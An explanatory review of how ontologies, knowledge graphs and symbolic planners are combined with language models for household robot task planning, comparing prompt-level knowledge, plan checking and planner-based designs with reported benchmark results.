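# Ontologies and knowledge graphs for language-model robot planning: where symbolic knowledge helps and where it does not

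## What ontologies and knowledge graphs are, and how a language model plans for a robot

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things a domain contains, the relations that can hold between them, and logical rules about both. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each linking two things by a named relation. Roboticists have used both since the 2000s to give robots general knowledge (a cup is a container) and local knowledge (this cup is in that cupboard).

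A large language model can turn a spoken request such as "put a cup on the table" into a list of actions for a robot, even if no engineer programmed that task. But the list may include a cup that isn't there or leave out the step of opening the cupboard. Structured knowledge is one remedy for these errors, though researchers disagree about how much planning should rely on it. Some want it to guide the model, some want a separate planning program to use it, and some expect a capable enough model to need little of it.

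### A kitchen in five facts

The kitchen has a one-handed robot, a table, and a cupboard with a cup inside. A knowledge graph holds this as triples, statements made of a subject, a relation and an object:

```
cup_3        type         Cup
cup_3        isInsideOf   cupboard_1
cupboard_1   isIn         kitchen_1
table_1      isIn         kitchen_1
robot_1      isIn         kitchen_1
```

The usual format for triples is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) explains that much of RDF's power comes from the same thing appearing in several triples. Here cupboard_1 is the object of one triple and the subject of another, so a program can follow the links from cup to cupboard to kitchen.

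These five are instance facts: they concern particular things. The ontology supplies the schema, meaning the classes, relations and rules that would hold in any kitchen. One rule is enough for now: Cup is a subclass of Container. A reasoner, a program that derives whatever follows logically from the stored facts and rules, combines this with the first triple and adds a sixth:

```
cup_3        type         Container
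```

Nobody entered that fact, but queries can now find it. SPARQL is the standard query language for triples, and a query in it is a pattern with gaps. This one asks for every container inside the cupboard:

```
SELECT ?x
WHERE { ?x  rdf:type     :Container .
        ?x  :isInsideOf  :cupboard_1 }
```

The question mark indicates a variable. According to W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), each solution is one way of filling the variables so that the whole pattern matches the data. The only solution here is cup_3. Without the reasoner, the query would have no solution, because the stored triple has only the word Cup.

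In a real system, the derived facts soon outnumber the entered ones. *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds a planner for simulated houses on such a store. In one house with 388 objects, the reasoner expanded 2,908 triples to 19,394. When the robot carries a toothbrush into the exercise room, the software updates only the robot's location, and the reasoner derives the toothbrush's new room, floor and building.

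What the triples lack is any account of what the robot's actions change. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) supplies a notation for that. Here is one action:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?x ?c)
  :precondition (and (isInsideOf ?x ?c) (isOpen ?c) (not (handFull)))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (handFull) (not (isInsideOf ?x ?c))))
```

The robot can pick x out of c only if x is inside c, c is open and the robot's hand is free. Afterwards it holds x, its hand is full, and x is no longer in c. Two more actions, *open* and *placeOn*, have conditions and effects in the same style.

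John and Koopmann (2024), in *Planning with OWL-DL Ontologies (Extended Version)*, give the standard definitions. A state *s* is a finite set of facts. The effect of an action consists of facts to delete and facts to add, and the action applies only in a state that satisfies its precondition. It then produces the new state

*s′* = (*s* \ *del*) ∪ *add*

For the cup, *del* is isInsideOf(cup_3, cupboard_1), and *add* is holding(cup_3) and handFull. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when the robot executes it. A symbolic planner is a program that searches for such a sequence. Given the goal isOn(cup_3, table_1), it returns the plan open(cupboard_1), pick(cup_3, cupboard_1), placeOn(cup_3, table_1).

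### Ontology, knowledge graph, scene graph, PDDL domain

| | What it holds | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology | Classes, relations and rules for a domain | Every cup is a container |
| Knowledge graph | Facts about particular things, as triples | cup_3 is inside cupboard_1 |
| Scene graph | The layout of one environment: rooms, objects, spatial relations, sometimes shapes and joints | cupboard_1 stands by the wall and its door turns on a hinge |
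| PDDL domain | Action definitions, with the predicates they use | Picking from a cupboard requires that it be open |

People confuse ontologies and knowledge graphs partly because authors use the words differently. In description logic, the family of logics behind the ontology language OWL, an ontology often includes both general axioms (the "TBox") and assertions about individuals (the "ABox"). *Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026) uses the word this way, so the location of cup_3 would count as part of the ontology. Nguyen, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Actionable Robot Knowledge Bases by Combining 3D Scene Graphs*, use the narrower sense, in which the ontology defines the classes and the knowledge graph stores the instances.

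Nguyen and colleagues also show where a scene graph falls short of a knowledge graph. They start from simulator scene graphs, in which each body has child bodies, joints, geometries and physical properties such as mass. This is enough to compute how a cupboard door swings, but not to answer whether the milk is in a container, because nothing links the cupboard's body to the class Cupboard. They therefore label the nodes with ontology classes, convert the result to a knowledge graph, and query it for the information a table-setting robot needs. Other scene graphs already include room and object names, which makes them close to knowledge graphs without the rules.

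An ontology and a PDDL domain both define a set of types and relations, but ontology rules describe what holds at any one moment, while a PDDL domain describes how an action turns one moment into the next. Nam and colleagues give each ontology class a PDDL type and each relation a predicate of the same name, so stored facts can go to the planner without translation. The PDDL counterpart of the knowledge graph is the *problem*, a second file that contains the objects, the starting state and the goal.

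### What a missing fact means

The five triples don't record whether the cupboard is open or whether the robot's hand is free. An ontology reasoner and a planner draw different conclusions from these missing facts.

OWL works under the open-world assumption: a fact missing from the store is unknown. Planners work under the closed-world assumption, where a missing fact is false. Standard planning languages go a step further, as *Expressivity of Planning with Horn Description Logic Ontologies (Technical Report)* (2022) points out, and do not allow new objects to appear either. For the planner, then, the cupboard is closed, the hand is free, and cup_3 is the only cup in the world. For the reasoner none of this follows. (The line does not fall neatly between planners and knowledge bases. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (2024) notes that Prolog, the logic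 programming language behind many knowledge bases, makes the closed-world assumption too.)

Each convention suits its use, because the formula for *s′* needs a definite state, while an ontology is meant for domains whose descriptions are incomplete. Errors can arise when a planner takes its facts from an ontology. If the robot is holding a sponge but nobody recorded it, the planner finds no handFull fact, treats the hand as free, and tells the robot to grasp the cup with that hand.

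The open-world assumption also affects how a reasoner handles bad data. RDF Schema, the basic language for RDF vocabularies, lets an engineer declare that the subject of *holds* is always a Robot. If someone mistakenly enters that table_1 holds cup_3, a database constraint would reject the entry, but an RDF reasoner would conclude that table_1 is a robot. W3C's primer gives a harmless example of the same inference, in which a reasoner uses a rule about who can know to conclude from "Bob knows Alice" that Bob is a person. An ontology catches bad data only if its rules make the error a contradiction, for example by stating that nothing is both a table and a robot.

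There are several ways to connect a closed-world planner to an open-world ontology. John and Koopmann keep two views of each state, one for the planner and one for the ontology, with an interface between them. In their example, a two-handed robot picks up two blocks. The planner records both *holds* facts, the interface copies them into the ontology, and the reasoner derives that the robot belongs to the class FullHands. The planner then receives this conclusion as a fact that it can use in preconditions. A cruder method is to use a SPARQL query, which can test for the absence of a triple and so get a closed-world answer from an open-world store. Nam and colleagues instead assume that the store describes the scene completely, which is easier to achieve in a simulator than in a house.

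### Ontologies in robots before language models

Before language models, a person wrote the robot's program and a knowledge base supplied details the program left out. *A review and comparison of ontology-based approaches to robot autonomy* (Olivares-Alarcos, Beßler and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers take knowledge out of the program and store it in small reusable pieces, such as grasping objects by their handles, holding filled containers upright and not squeezing breakable things too hard. At run time the program sends a query such as "How should I pick up the object in front of me?", and a reasoner combines the relevant pieces into a suggested grasp. Two robots can share the piece of knowledge about handles only if they use the same definitions of "handle" and "grasp", which the ontology provided.

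The best-known system of this kind is KnowRob. Tenorth and Beetz introduced it in *KNOWROB* (2009) to help household robots do "the right thing to the right object in the right way". Their longer 2013 journal article, *KnowRob*, addresses the gap between a request like "set the table" and the precise parameters that a control program needs. Much of the system's knowledge is virtual, meaning that the software computes it when a query arrives instead of storing it beforehand. KnowRob was later used alongside SOMA, the Socio-physical Model of Activities, an ontology of everyday actions, the objects that take part in them and the roles they play. SOMA gives robots a vocabulary for labelling logs of what they did and why. *EASELAN* (2025) uses the same vocabulary to annotate recordings of people, so that human and robot activity can be compared. *Towards a Neuronally Consistent Ontology for Robotic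 Agents* (2023) used brain scans to test whether SOMA's categories match the way people process everyday events. Nguyen and colleagues built their 2025 pipeline on both KnowRob and SOMA.

In parallel, a study group at the engineering association IEEE started work on a standard in 2011. IEEE published it in 2015 as 1872-2015, the work of 166 experts from 23 nations according to ANSI's *IEEE Develops Self-Knowledge Standard for Robots* (2015). Its core, an ontology called CORA, defines four main entities: robot part, robot, complex robot and robotic system. IEEE later added an extension for autonomous robots, 1872.2-2021, and lists the description of system architectures among its uses (IEEE, 2022). *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* notes that CORA gives only necessary conditions for its ambiguous terms, in order to suit a broad community. A reasoner can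 therefore derive some of a thing's properties from the fact that it is a robot, but cannot derive from its properties that it is a robot. CORA's language also supports little beyond simple classification queries, so anyone building a robot has to specialise the ontology first.

### How a language model writes a plan

A language model can take over writing the robot's program. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of the robot's actions and usually some description of the room. The model continues that text with a list of steps. Other software parses the list and calls the robot's skills one by one, and a motion planner finds the arm and wheel movements for each skill. Choosing the steps is called task planning, and all the errors described below arise there.

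*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) splits the model's role into four abilities. Goal interpretation turns "put a cup on the table" into isOn(cup_3, table_1). This includes grounding, or tying the words "a cup" to an actual object. Subgoal decomposition lists intermediate states (cupboard open, cup in hand), and action sequencing produces the steps. Transition modelling produces action definitions like the one for *pick* above. Some systems use the model for all four and others for only one.

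For the kitchen request, four faulty plans illustrate the usual ways of going wrong:

- pick(mug_7, cupboard_1). There is no mug_7, so the model has named a missing object.
- pick(cup_3, cupboard_1), placeOn(cup_3, table_1). The cupboard is still shut, and the precondition isOpen fails.
- pick(cup_3, cupboard_1), open(cupboard_1), placeOn(cup_3, table_1). All the right steps are there, in the wrong order.
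- pick(table_1), placeOn(table_1, cupboard_1). The robot cannot lift a table. Researchers call this an affordance error, an affordance being what an object allows a given agent to do with it.

Li and colleagues counted such errors for 18 models in two household simulators. In BEHAVIOR, which has the longer tasks, averaging 14.6 steps, GPT-4o left out a necessary step in 36% of its plans and got the order wrong in 9%. It invented objects or actions in 1% and made affordance errors in 1%. For o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, missing steps fell to 6% and wrong orders to zero. But in VirtualHome, the other simulator, o1-preview invented objects or actions in 11.5% of its plans, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and newer ones plan better, so the figures are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often they make them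 now. Models that work from images share at least some of these faults. *EmbodiedEval* (2025) found that they confidently described absent objects and overlooked ones in plain view.

A user can also ask for an object that isn't there. Nam and colleagues, for example, tested a request to fetch a skateboard from the living room in a house that has no skateboard. SayPlan is an earlier system that passes scene-graph facts to the model as text. Given ten impossible requests of this sort, it planned for a wrong object or goal three times and returned no plan the other seven, though it had no way to ask the user what they meant.

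Li and colleagues also found an error in the goal rather than the plan. For the task "serve a meal", every model they tested gave a goal that put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate, so text is a poor source for facts that everyone takes for granted.

### Where knowledge can enter

Take the plan that forgets to open the cupboard. The fact that would have prevented it can enter at three points.

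Software can add symbolic knowledge to the prompt by writing the relevant triples and rules as text, for example that cup_3 is in cupboard_1, that the cupboard is closed, and that a closed cupboard must be opened before anything is taken out. A large store will not fit in the prompt or will make the useful facts hard for the model to find, so many systems retrieve only the facts needed for the request. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When the retrieval follows the links of a graph, such as from cup_3 to cupboard_1 to the state of its door, it is usually called GraphRAG.

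Knowledge can also be used to check the model's plan. A program steps through the plan, updates the state by the formula for *s′*, and stops at the first action whose precondition fails. In the kitchen example, it stops at *pick*. SayPlan then returns the simulator's feedback to the model for another attempt. The system in *Plan your Self-Adaptation!* keeps checking preconditions while the robot acts and replans if one no longer holds, so it would detect if somebody closed the cupboard halfway through.

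The third place is the input of a symbolic planner. The model translates the request into the goal isOn(cup_3, table_1), the software takes the starting state from the store, and the planner, rather than the model, finds the sequence of steps, including *open*. In some versions the model also writes the starting state or the action definitions, and can make errors in them.

Knowledge in a prompt is advisory, because the model may act on it, misread it or ignore it. Knowledge is binding when a program outside the model enforces it, as a planner does with its input. A check on the model's plans is binding if no plan can reach the motors without passing it. The check is only advisory if its error message goes back into the prompt and the next plan runs unchecked.

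Even binding knowledge constrains only what it covers. A planner given the goal isOn(chicken, table) will produce a valid plan that puts the chicken directly on the table, without a plate. Binding knowledge also holds the robot to errors in the store. If someone has moved cup_3 to the dishwasher since the last update, a checker will reject the correct plan. If the knowledge is only advisory, the model can still plan from a new camera image.

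## The view that explicit knowledge should guide and constrain the model

Some researchers accept that a language model will write a robot's plans, but want it to work from knowledge that people have written down and can inspect. They argue that a model recalls facts about the world only approximately, and that mistakes which are only a nuisance in a chat can cause damage when a robot acts on them. If a plan's claims are written in a formal vocabulary, a program can check them. They conclude that explicit knowledge should steer the model and, where possible, stop it.

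### The argument, premise by premise

*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, argues that language models hold an enormous amount of knowledge implicitly, and that it is hard to establish formally when or how a model will use any given piece. An engineer can read the triple that puts cup_3 in cupboard_1, correct it, and work out what a reasoner will derive from it, but has no comparable way to look up what a model "knows" about cupboards.

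The claim that language models offer no guarantee of correctness is weaker than the claim that they get facts wrong, but it will probably hold for longer, because newer models could make fewer mistakes and still offer no guarantee. A symbolic reasoner guarantees that its conclusions follow from the stored facts, but those conclusions can still be false if the facts are false.

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the premise about danger with a robot told to put knives in the dishwasher in a kitchen that has none. The model invents a dishwasher, and the robot leaves the knives in an empty cabinet or presses buttons on a bare wall. To find out how readily models do this, Chakraborty and colleagues altered the prompts in Li and colleagues' household benchmark so that the request no longer fitted the scene, then tested 12 models on 2,574 such prompts. In the most extreme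 version, they replaced all the objects in the scene with objects from an unrelated one, so that the only right answer was to plan nothing.

In the simulator VirtualHome, this raised the share of objects named by GPT-4o that did not exist from 1% to 37%. The share rose from 2% to 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from zero to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the other simulator, BEHAVIOR, Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash named no non-existent objects, while GPT-4o reached 32%. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 36% in VirtualHome, six times the rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The harm is an inference, since Chakraborty and colleagues examined the goals that the models wrote and did not run any of them on a robot.

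The experiment also counts against a mild version of this view, in which adding facts to the prompt is enough. The prompts already listed the objects in the scene, and the models still named missing ones. Feedback helped more when it was specific. In the harshest version of the test, Llama 3 8B mentioned 66% of the missing objects it was asked about. After general guidance it still mentioned 59%. A message naming the objects it had invented reduced this to 25%, a large improvement that could still send a robot looking for things that aren't there.

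The last premise is that formal vocabularies make commitments checkable. The kitchen plan that begins pick(mug_7, cupboard_1) commits the robot to the claims that mug_7 exists, that it is inside cupboard_1, and that cupboard_1 is open. An English sentence such as "get the mug out of the cupboard" carries the same commitments, but a program cannot check them until something matches the words to terms in the store. If a query then finds no mug_7, the software can reject the plan, provided that an engineer has declared the inventory complete. Otherwise an OWL reasoner treats the existence of mug_7 as unknown.

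An ontology's classes let a checker test whether an object is the right kind of thing as well as whether it is present. In the HEAL test set, when the request was to turn on a washing machine and the bathroom contained only a shower, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. A check for missing objects would not catch this error, because the shower exists. A checker could catch it only if the request had entered the system as a goal about the class WashingMachine and the ontology made that class disjoint from Shower.

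Chaudhri and colleagues expect curated knowledge to beat learned knowledge where the rules are readily available, as with axioms about space, and where accuracy and transparency matter a great deal, as in calculating income tax. Another of their examples, that people easily outdo chatbots at basic arithmetic, is now out of date. Only part of a household robot's job fits their description. A rule can state that a cupboard must always be open before the robot reaches in, but nobody has a list of axioms for guessing where a family keeps its spare mugs.

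Chaudhri and colleagues also concede that triples of the kind found in ConceptNet, a large public store of everyday facts, are often too weak to express general knowledge. They acknowledge that formal theories have trouble with ordinary words such as "contains", which expresses different relations in "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol". They also note that the Winograd schema challenge, in which a program works out what a pronoun refers to, was meant to test common sense, but programs came to do well on it without any explicit store of common-sense knowledge. They define a knowledge resource as a body of curated knowledge that people can examine and verify. This definition includes unambiguous natural language as well as ontologies and rules, so an argument for explicit knowledge is not necessarily an argument for OWL.

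Even if a program could check a claim, the system may not include one that does. The argument supports binding use of explicit knowledge, but a system can broadly follow it and still make only advisory use of that knowledge.

### Sridharan: the model as one tool among several

In *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, Sridharan, a roboticist at the University of Edinburgh, describes a fundamental mismatch between what robots need and what large models offer. Robots have to make decisions at several levels with incomplete knowledge, often with little computing power and few training examples. They also have to revise their beliefs as they go and explain themselves in terms of goals and beliefs. Large models are excellent predictors on well-defined tasks, but they are opaque, expensive to run, and liable to make arbitrary decisions in truly novel situations. Sridharan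 also objects to starting with a neural network and then using logic to constrain it, because that commits the designer to one narrow kind of representation from the start.

His alternative starts with the architecture and adds networks where they help. It relies heavily on refinement, which means describing the same world at two or more levels of detail with a formal link between them. In the kitchen, a coarse description would have the cup move from the cupboard to the table, and a fine one would have the gripper close on the handle at a particular spot on the shelf. The robot plans at the coarse level with logical reasoning. For each step, it then picks out the relevant part of the fine description and reasons about it with probabilities. Sridharan also uses simple decision rules that deliberately ignore some information, an idea he traces to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality.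 He adds learning on demand. In a system for judging whether a stack of objects was stable, the robot first reasoned from what it already knew, and trained a network only on the cases where that reasoning gave no answer or a wrong one.

Language models have a limited role in this scheme. For a household agent, Sridharan's group used one to predict which tasks were likely to come next, given the recent history of chores. A planner based on logic, probability or both then treated the current and expected tasks as a joint goal and chose the actions. For example, a robot that expects to lay the table after washing up can leave the plates out instead of putting them away. Sridharan reports that this was substantially more accurate and efficient than using models alone, knowledge alone, or no anticipation, but his essay gives no figures for the comparison. For a related problem, in which agents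 cooperate without prior coordination, he reports that his system learned from 5,000 training examples instead of several hundred thousand.

The essay makes an argument and illustrates it with examples, most of them from its author's own laboratory. Its criticisms of the models rely largely on studies from 2023 and 2024. Progress since then is most likely to have weakened the criticism that the models make arbitrary decisions. It is less likely to have weakened the criticisms that they are opaque and need a lot of computing power, at least for a robot that has to carry its own computer.

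### Onto-LLM-TAMP: a rule looked up and put in the prompt

Ud Din, Rosell and colleagues (2026), in *Onto-LLM-TAMP*, take a milder position, in which an ontology improves the prompt but the model still does the planning. They started from LLM-TAMP, an existing task and motion planner in which a language model proposes both the actions and the positions for each one. They were concerned that the order of words in a request can ruin the plan. If the user asks for a banana, an apple and a bowl in a plate, a model may put the fruit down first and then set the bowl on top of it.

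Their system handles the request in this sequence:

1. A standard language-processing library, spaCy, labels each word with its grammatical role. The software keeps the verb if it is one of five that the robot supports (*clean*, *arrange*, *put*, *serve* and *stack*), and keeps the nouns that are its objects. Here that gives *put* and *banana, apple, bowl, plate*.
2. SPARQL queries look up the type of each object in a small kitchen ontology. The banana and apple come back as FoodItem, the bowl and plate as Crockery.
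3. More queries fetch the rule for each pair of verb and type, along with a short description in English that an engineer has stored with it.
4. A camera and two vision programs find the objects and their exact positions. The software writes these up as text, with each object's type from the ontology and its dimensions from a 3D model.
5. All of this goes into a fixed template together with the user's words, and the language model returns a list such as: pick the bowl, place it at a given position and angle, pick the apple, and so on.
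6. A motion planner looks for a collision-free path for each action. If it finds none, it sends the reason back to the language model, which revises the plan.

The knowledge that matters most is in the rules of step 3. The one for crockery, in description logic, is

```
Rule1 ⊑ ActionPriority ⊓ ∃hasAction.Put
        ⊓ ∃hasObjectType.Crockery ⊓ ∃hasPriority.1
```

which reads: Rule 1 is a kind of action priority that applies to the action Put and the type Crockery and has priority 1. A matching rule gives FoodItem priority 2. The lower number goes first, so the prompt contains an instruction to place crockery before food. Despite the notation, very little inference goes on here. The system looks up a type, looks up a number and a sentence, and pastes the sentence into the prompt.

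Ud Din and colleagues compared this with plain LLM-TAMP on ten requests in a simulator, running each request 100 times. Eight of the requests formed four pairs. In each pair, one request named the objects in an order that works and the other changed the order. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model's plan was correct.

| Request | LLM-TAMP, workable order | With ontology, workable order | LLM-TAMP, changed order | With ontology, changed order |
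|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit and a bowl in a plate | 99.5 | 99.7 | 30.7 | 99.4 |
| Clean the table | 96.4 | 98.8 | 42.8 | 98.3 |
| Serve breakfast | 98.4 | 98.7 | 20.8 | 98.6 |
| Stack a cup and two plates on a third plate | 98.9 | 98.7 | 17.2 | 98.1 |

The ontology adds almost nothing when the user happens to name things in a workable order. When the order changes, the baseline performs much worse, while the version with the ontology performs almost as well as before and needs fewer attempts. For the reordered fruit and bowl, the baseline called the language model 8.6 times on average, compared with 2.6 with the ontology. The baseline also received the motion planner's feedback, but this didn't help much, presumably because a message that a position is blocked doesn't show that the bowl should have gone first.

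The remaining two requests were vaguer. The first told the robot to move "crockery items" to one table and "boxed food items" to another without naming any object, and the second told it to stack "cup and plates". The baseline never succeeded at either. With the ontology, the plans for the first request were correct 48.1% of the time and the robot completed the task in 41.6% of runs. For the second request, these figures were 68.1% and 61.8%.

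### How much of this is due to the ontology

The gains are large, but the prompt effectively gives the model the answer. The error under study is putting food down before crockery, and the rule added to the prompt is to put crockery down before food. The same applies to the vague stacking request, where Ud Din and colleagues attribute the 68.1% to a description from the reasoner that objects with larger bounding boxes come first. The experiment measures whether a language model follows an ordering instruction it is given, which it mostly does.

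A third condition would have helped, in which the same sentence about crockery and food was typed into the fixed template without an ontology. Without that ablation, the experiment cannot separate the value of the information from the value of storing it as an ontology. On these ten requests, the typed sentence would probably do about as well. That would be consistent with the view of Chaudhri and colleagues, who already count a clear sentence that people can verify as explicit knowledge, but it would make the original result weaker evidence for ontologies in particular.

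An ontology could let existing rules cover new objects. A rule about Crockery applies to every object of that type, so an engineer can add a teapot by labelling it, without writing a new rule. The experiment hardly tests this, because its kitchen has only a handful of objects and the engineers defined the ontology in advance. The camera can find an object in the scene, but the system does not add new types to the ontology while it runs, so an object that the ontology doesn't cover has no type and therefore no priority. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a language model might extend the ontology as new objects turn up.

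The five verbs are a tight limit, since they leave out "move", "bring" and "fetch". "Set the table", the standard request in household robotics, contains none of the verbs the software recognises, so the query for a rule would find no match. On the ten test requests, the tagging step was right 98% of the time and the ontology lookup 90%. With typos, stray punctuation and unusual wording, accuracy fell to 82% and 78%. The language model would probably have coped with most of those typos, so here the symbolic stage is the more brittle of the two.

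The comparison across models shows what advisory use means in practice. Two robotics experts scored plans from GPT-4, Gemini, Cohere's model and LLaMA on the same ten requests, with 90% of the mark for meaning and 10% for form. Averaging the ten scores gives these results:

| Model | LLM-TAMP | With ontology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45 | 91 |
| Gemini | 45 | 73 |
| Cohere | 36 | 53 |
| LLaMA | 33 | 74 |

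Several of the averages that Ud Din and colleagues report, such as 55 for the GPT-4 baseline, do not match their own rows. Every model improves overall, but some gain far more than others from the same rules. Cohere's model scored zero on the reordered table-cleaning request both with and without the ontology. Gemini's score for stacking plates in an order that already worked fell from 100 to 10 once the ontology's text was in the prompt. Nothing in the system rejects a plan that breaks the priority rule. The motion planner rejects plans only for collisions and reach, so it may allow a bowl on top of a banana.

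The hardware evidence is more limited. A real robot arm carried out the fruit-and-bowl task, and two other demonstrations added obstacles and a plate that moved during the task, but Ud Din and colleagues report no success rates for any of these.

The retrieved sentence still helped. The baseline model's plans depended on the order in which the user happened to list things, and adding the sentence removed most of that dependence while taking about a tenth of a second. An engineer can find, read and change the sentence, so if the robot starts putting bowls down in the wrong order, there is a specific rule to inspect. This is the advantage claimed in the argument from guarantees. Current models may not need the sentence, since models newer than GPT-4 plan a good deal better.

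### Explanations: the ontology supplies the content, the model the wording

The same view also applies to explaining a robot's actions afterwards. People who work with robots want to know why one run took longer than another, and a language model can easily make up a reason. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, use an ontology to determine the content of the explanation and the language model only to rewrite it.

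Their setting copies an industrial job in which a robot and a person inspect a tray of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives. When the robot is unsure about a case, it leaves that case for the person. The group recorded 18 runs, all with the same person, and computed the number of inspections, the total time, and the number of times the robot was in doubt for each run.

For each property, the software then finds the shortest interval that contains at least 68% of the values, or 13 of the 18 runs. A run is typical if all three of its properties fall inside their intervals. Logical rules add comparisons between runs and store everything as triples. An existing algorithm collects the triples that distinguish two runs and joins them into text at one of three levels of detail. The text is accurate but nearly unreadable, with phrases like "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than", and averages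 1,789 words at the highest level. Finally, a small open-weight model, gpt-oss:20b, is instructed to make the text shorter and easier to read while keeping its meaning.

Eighteen runs give 153 pairs to compare. The model's versions were 33%, 86% and 93% shorter at the three levels, and the longest narratives shrank to 132 words. Scores on a standard readability formula, which rewards short words and sentences, rose from 68 to 81 at the middle level and from 48 to 85 at the highest. When a simulated user asked for something shorter still, the text at the highest level halved to about 61 words. In one bad failure, the model turned a 4,876-word narrative into a 941-word bulleted list with a far worse readability score than the original.

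The evidence that the explanations stay sound is weaker than the evidence that they are short. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured "semantic similarity", which averaged between 0.71 and 0.87, by counting the words that the two texts share after removing frequently used words. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so an explanation that reversed the comparison would get a perfect score. The evaluation also involved no users, and the short conference version, *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (2026), acknowledges that a complete evaluation may need them.

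The ontology therefore guarantees the narrative given to the model but not the model's output. To make the knowledge constrain that output, another program would have to convert the model's sentences back into triples and check them against the store before the robot spoke.

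## The view that the model should interpret and symbolic tools should plan

A rule in the prompt can improve a language model's plan, but the model can still get the steps wrong. Some researchers would instead have the model work out what the user wants and leave a symbolic program to find or check the sequence of actions. In these designs, the knowledge store supplies the planner's starting state, and the planner rejects any step that conflicts with the stored facts.

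### LLM-modulo: the model guesses and critics check

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) stated this view in a well-known paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They describe a language model as a vast but unreliable memory that can suggest a plausible plan for almost anything but can't guarantee or check that the plan works. Part of their argument is that a model takes about the same time to produce each token (a word or part of one) however hard the question is, so it can't be running a search whose length depends on the problem. This argument applies less well to newer models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and write more for harder problems.

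Kambhampati and colleagues base their experimental argument on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about restacking blocks. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the six models they list, solved 59% of 600 problems without a worked example. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects but kept the puzzle's logic the same, it solved none. Changing the names doesn't affect a symbolic planner, so the researchers concluded that the models were mostly recalling plans they had seen. On graph-colouring problems, GPT-4 did worse when it reviewed its own solutions, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

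In their remedy, LLM-modulo, the language model proposes a plan and a set of programs called critics check it. Hard critics test correctness, and one of them can be VAL, a standard program for checking a plan against a PDDL domain. Soft critics assess matters such as style or the user's preferences, and can themselves be language models. A controller collects the problems they find into a new prompt, and the model tries again. A human expert helps write the domain once, and the user may clarify the request, but nobody has to supervise the loop.

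With VAL's feedback, a model's success rate in Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. It rose to 70% in Logistics, a puzzle about deliveries, but reached only about 10% in the disguised version of Blocksworld. Any plan the loop returns is valid in the PDDL domain because it has passed VAL, but the loop may never return one, because VAL checks plans and doesn't generate them.

### The model as a translator

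A symbolic planner searches for the plan itself, so it can work without good guesses, but it needs a formal problem. Several groups have used language models to write one.

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an expert wrote the PDDL domain for each of seven kinds of task. GPT-4 then wrote the problem file from a description of the problem and one worked example, and Fast Downward, a widely used planner, searched for the plan. This method solved 90% of 20 Blocksworld problems, while GPT-4 alone, given the same kind of example, solved 30%. On a robot bartender task, the success rates were 100% and 0%. In a test on a real robot, the bin was on the way to the pantry, so the planner's solution had the robot put down the mustard bottle it was carrying, throw away a soup can and pick up the bottle again. GPT-4's own plan made a separate trip for the can and required 31 units of travel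 instead of 22.

The translation was the weak point. Without a worked example, the system solved no problems in any domain. In one such attempt, GPT-4 invented a predicate and omitted the fact that a block was on the table. Even with the example, most failures came from errors in the problem file. In a floor-painting task, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the planner found no route between them.

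*DELTA* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2024) gives the model even more to write. The model writes the domain file from an English description of the actions, removes irrelevant objects from a scene graph, writes the problem file, and splits a long goal into smaller ones that Fast Downward solves in order. With GPT-4o, DELTA succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials on four kinds of household task, in homes with 31 to 42 objects. SayPlan, where the model writes the plan itself and revises it after feedback from a simulator, succeeded in 40% to 71%. Splitting the goal cut planning time from tens of seconds to about a hundredth of a second in most cases, but raised success only slightly. The most common error, in 37 of 600 trials, was a wrong fact in a generated file, such as listing two unconnected rooms as neighbours.

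A robot with a knowledge store can avoid some of these errors, because software can copy the objects and starting state from the store and the model only has to write the goal. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this narrower job with GPT-3.5 in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*. When asked to set a table for two, the model filled in the missing details and wrote a goal with two cups, two plates and two sets of utensils. But it could fail on "Put the pen into the box that has three books", which requires counting the books listed in the scene description.

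Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals written by employees of a video game testing company. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available predicates and objects, and the correct answer was to say so. The models were right on 92% to 96% of the 90 goals, but each still wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 that could not be expressed. For a robot, this is worse than a refusal because the planner may well find a valid plan for a goal the user never had.

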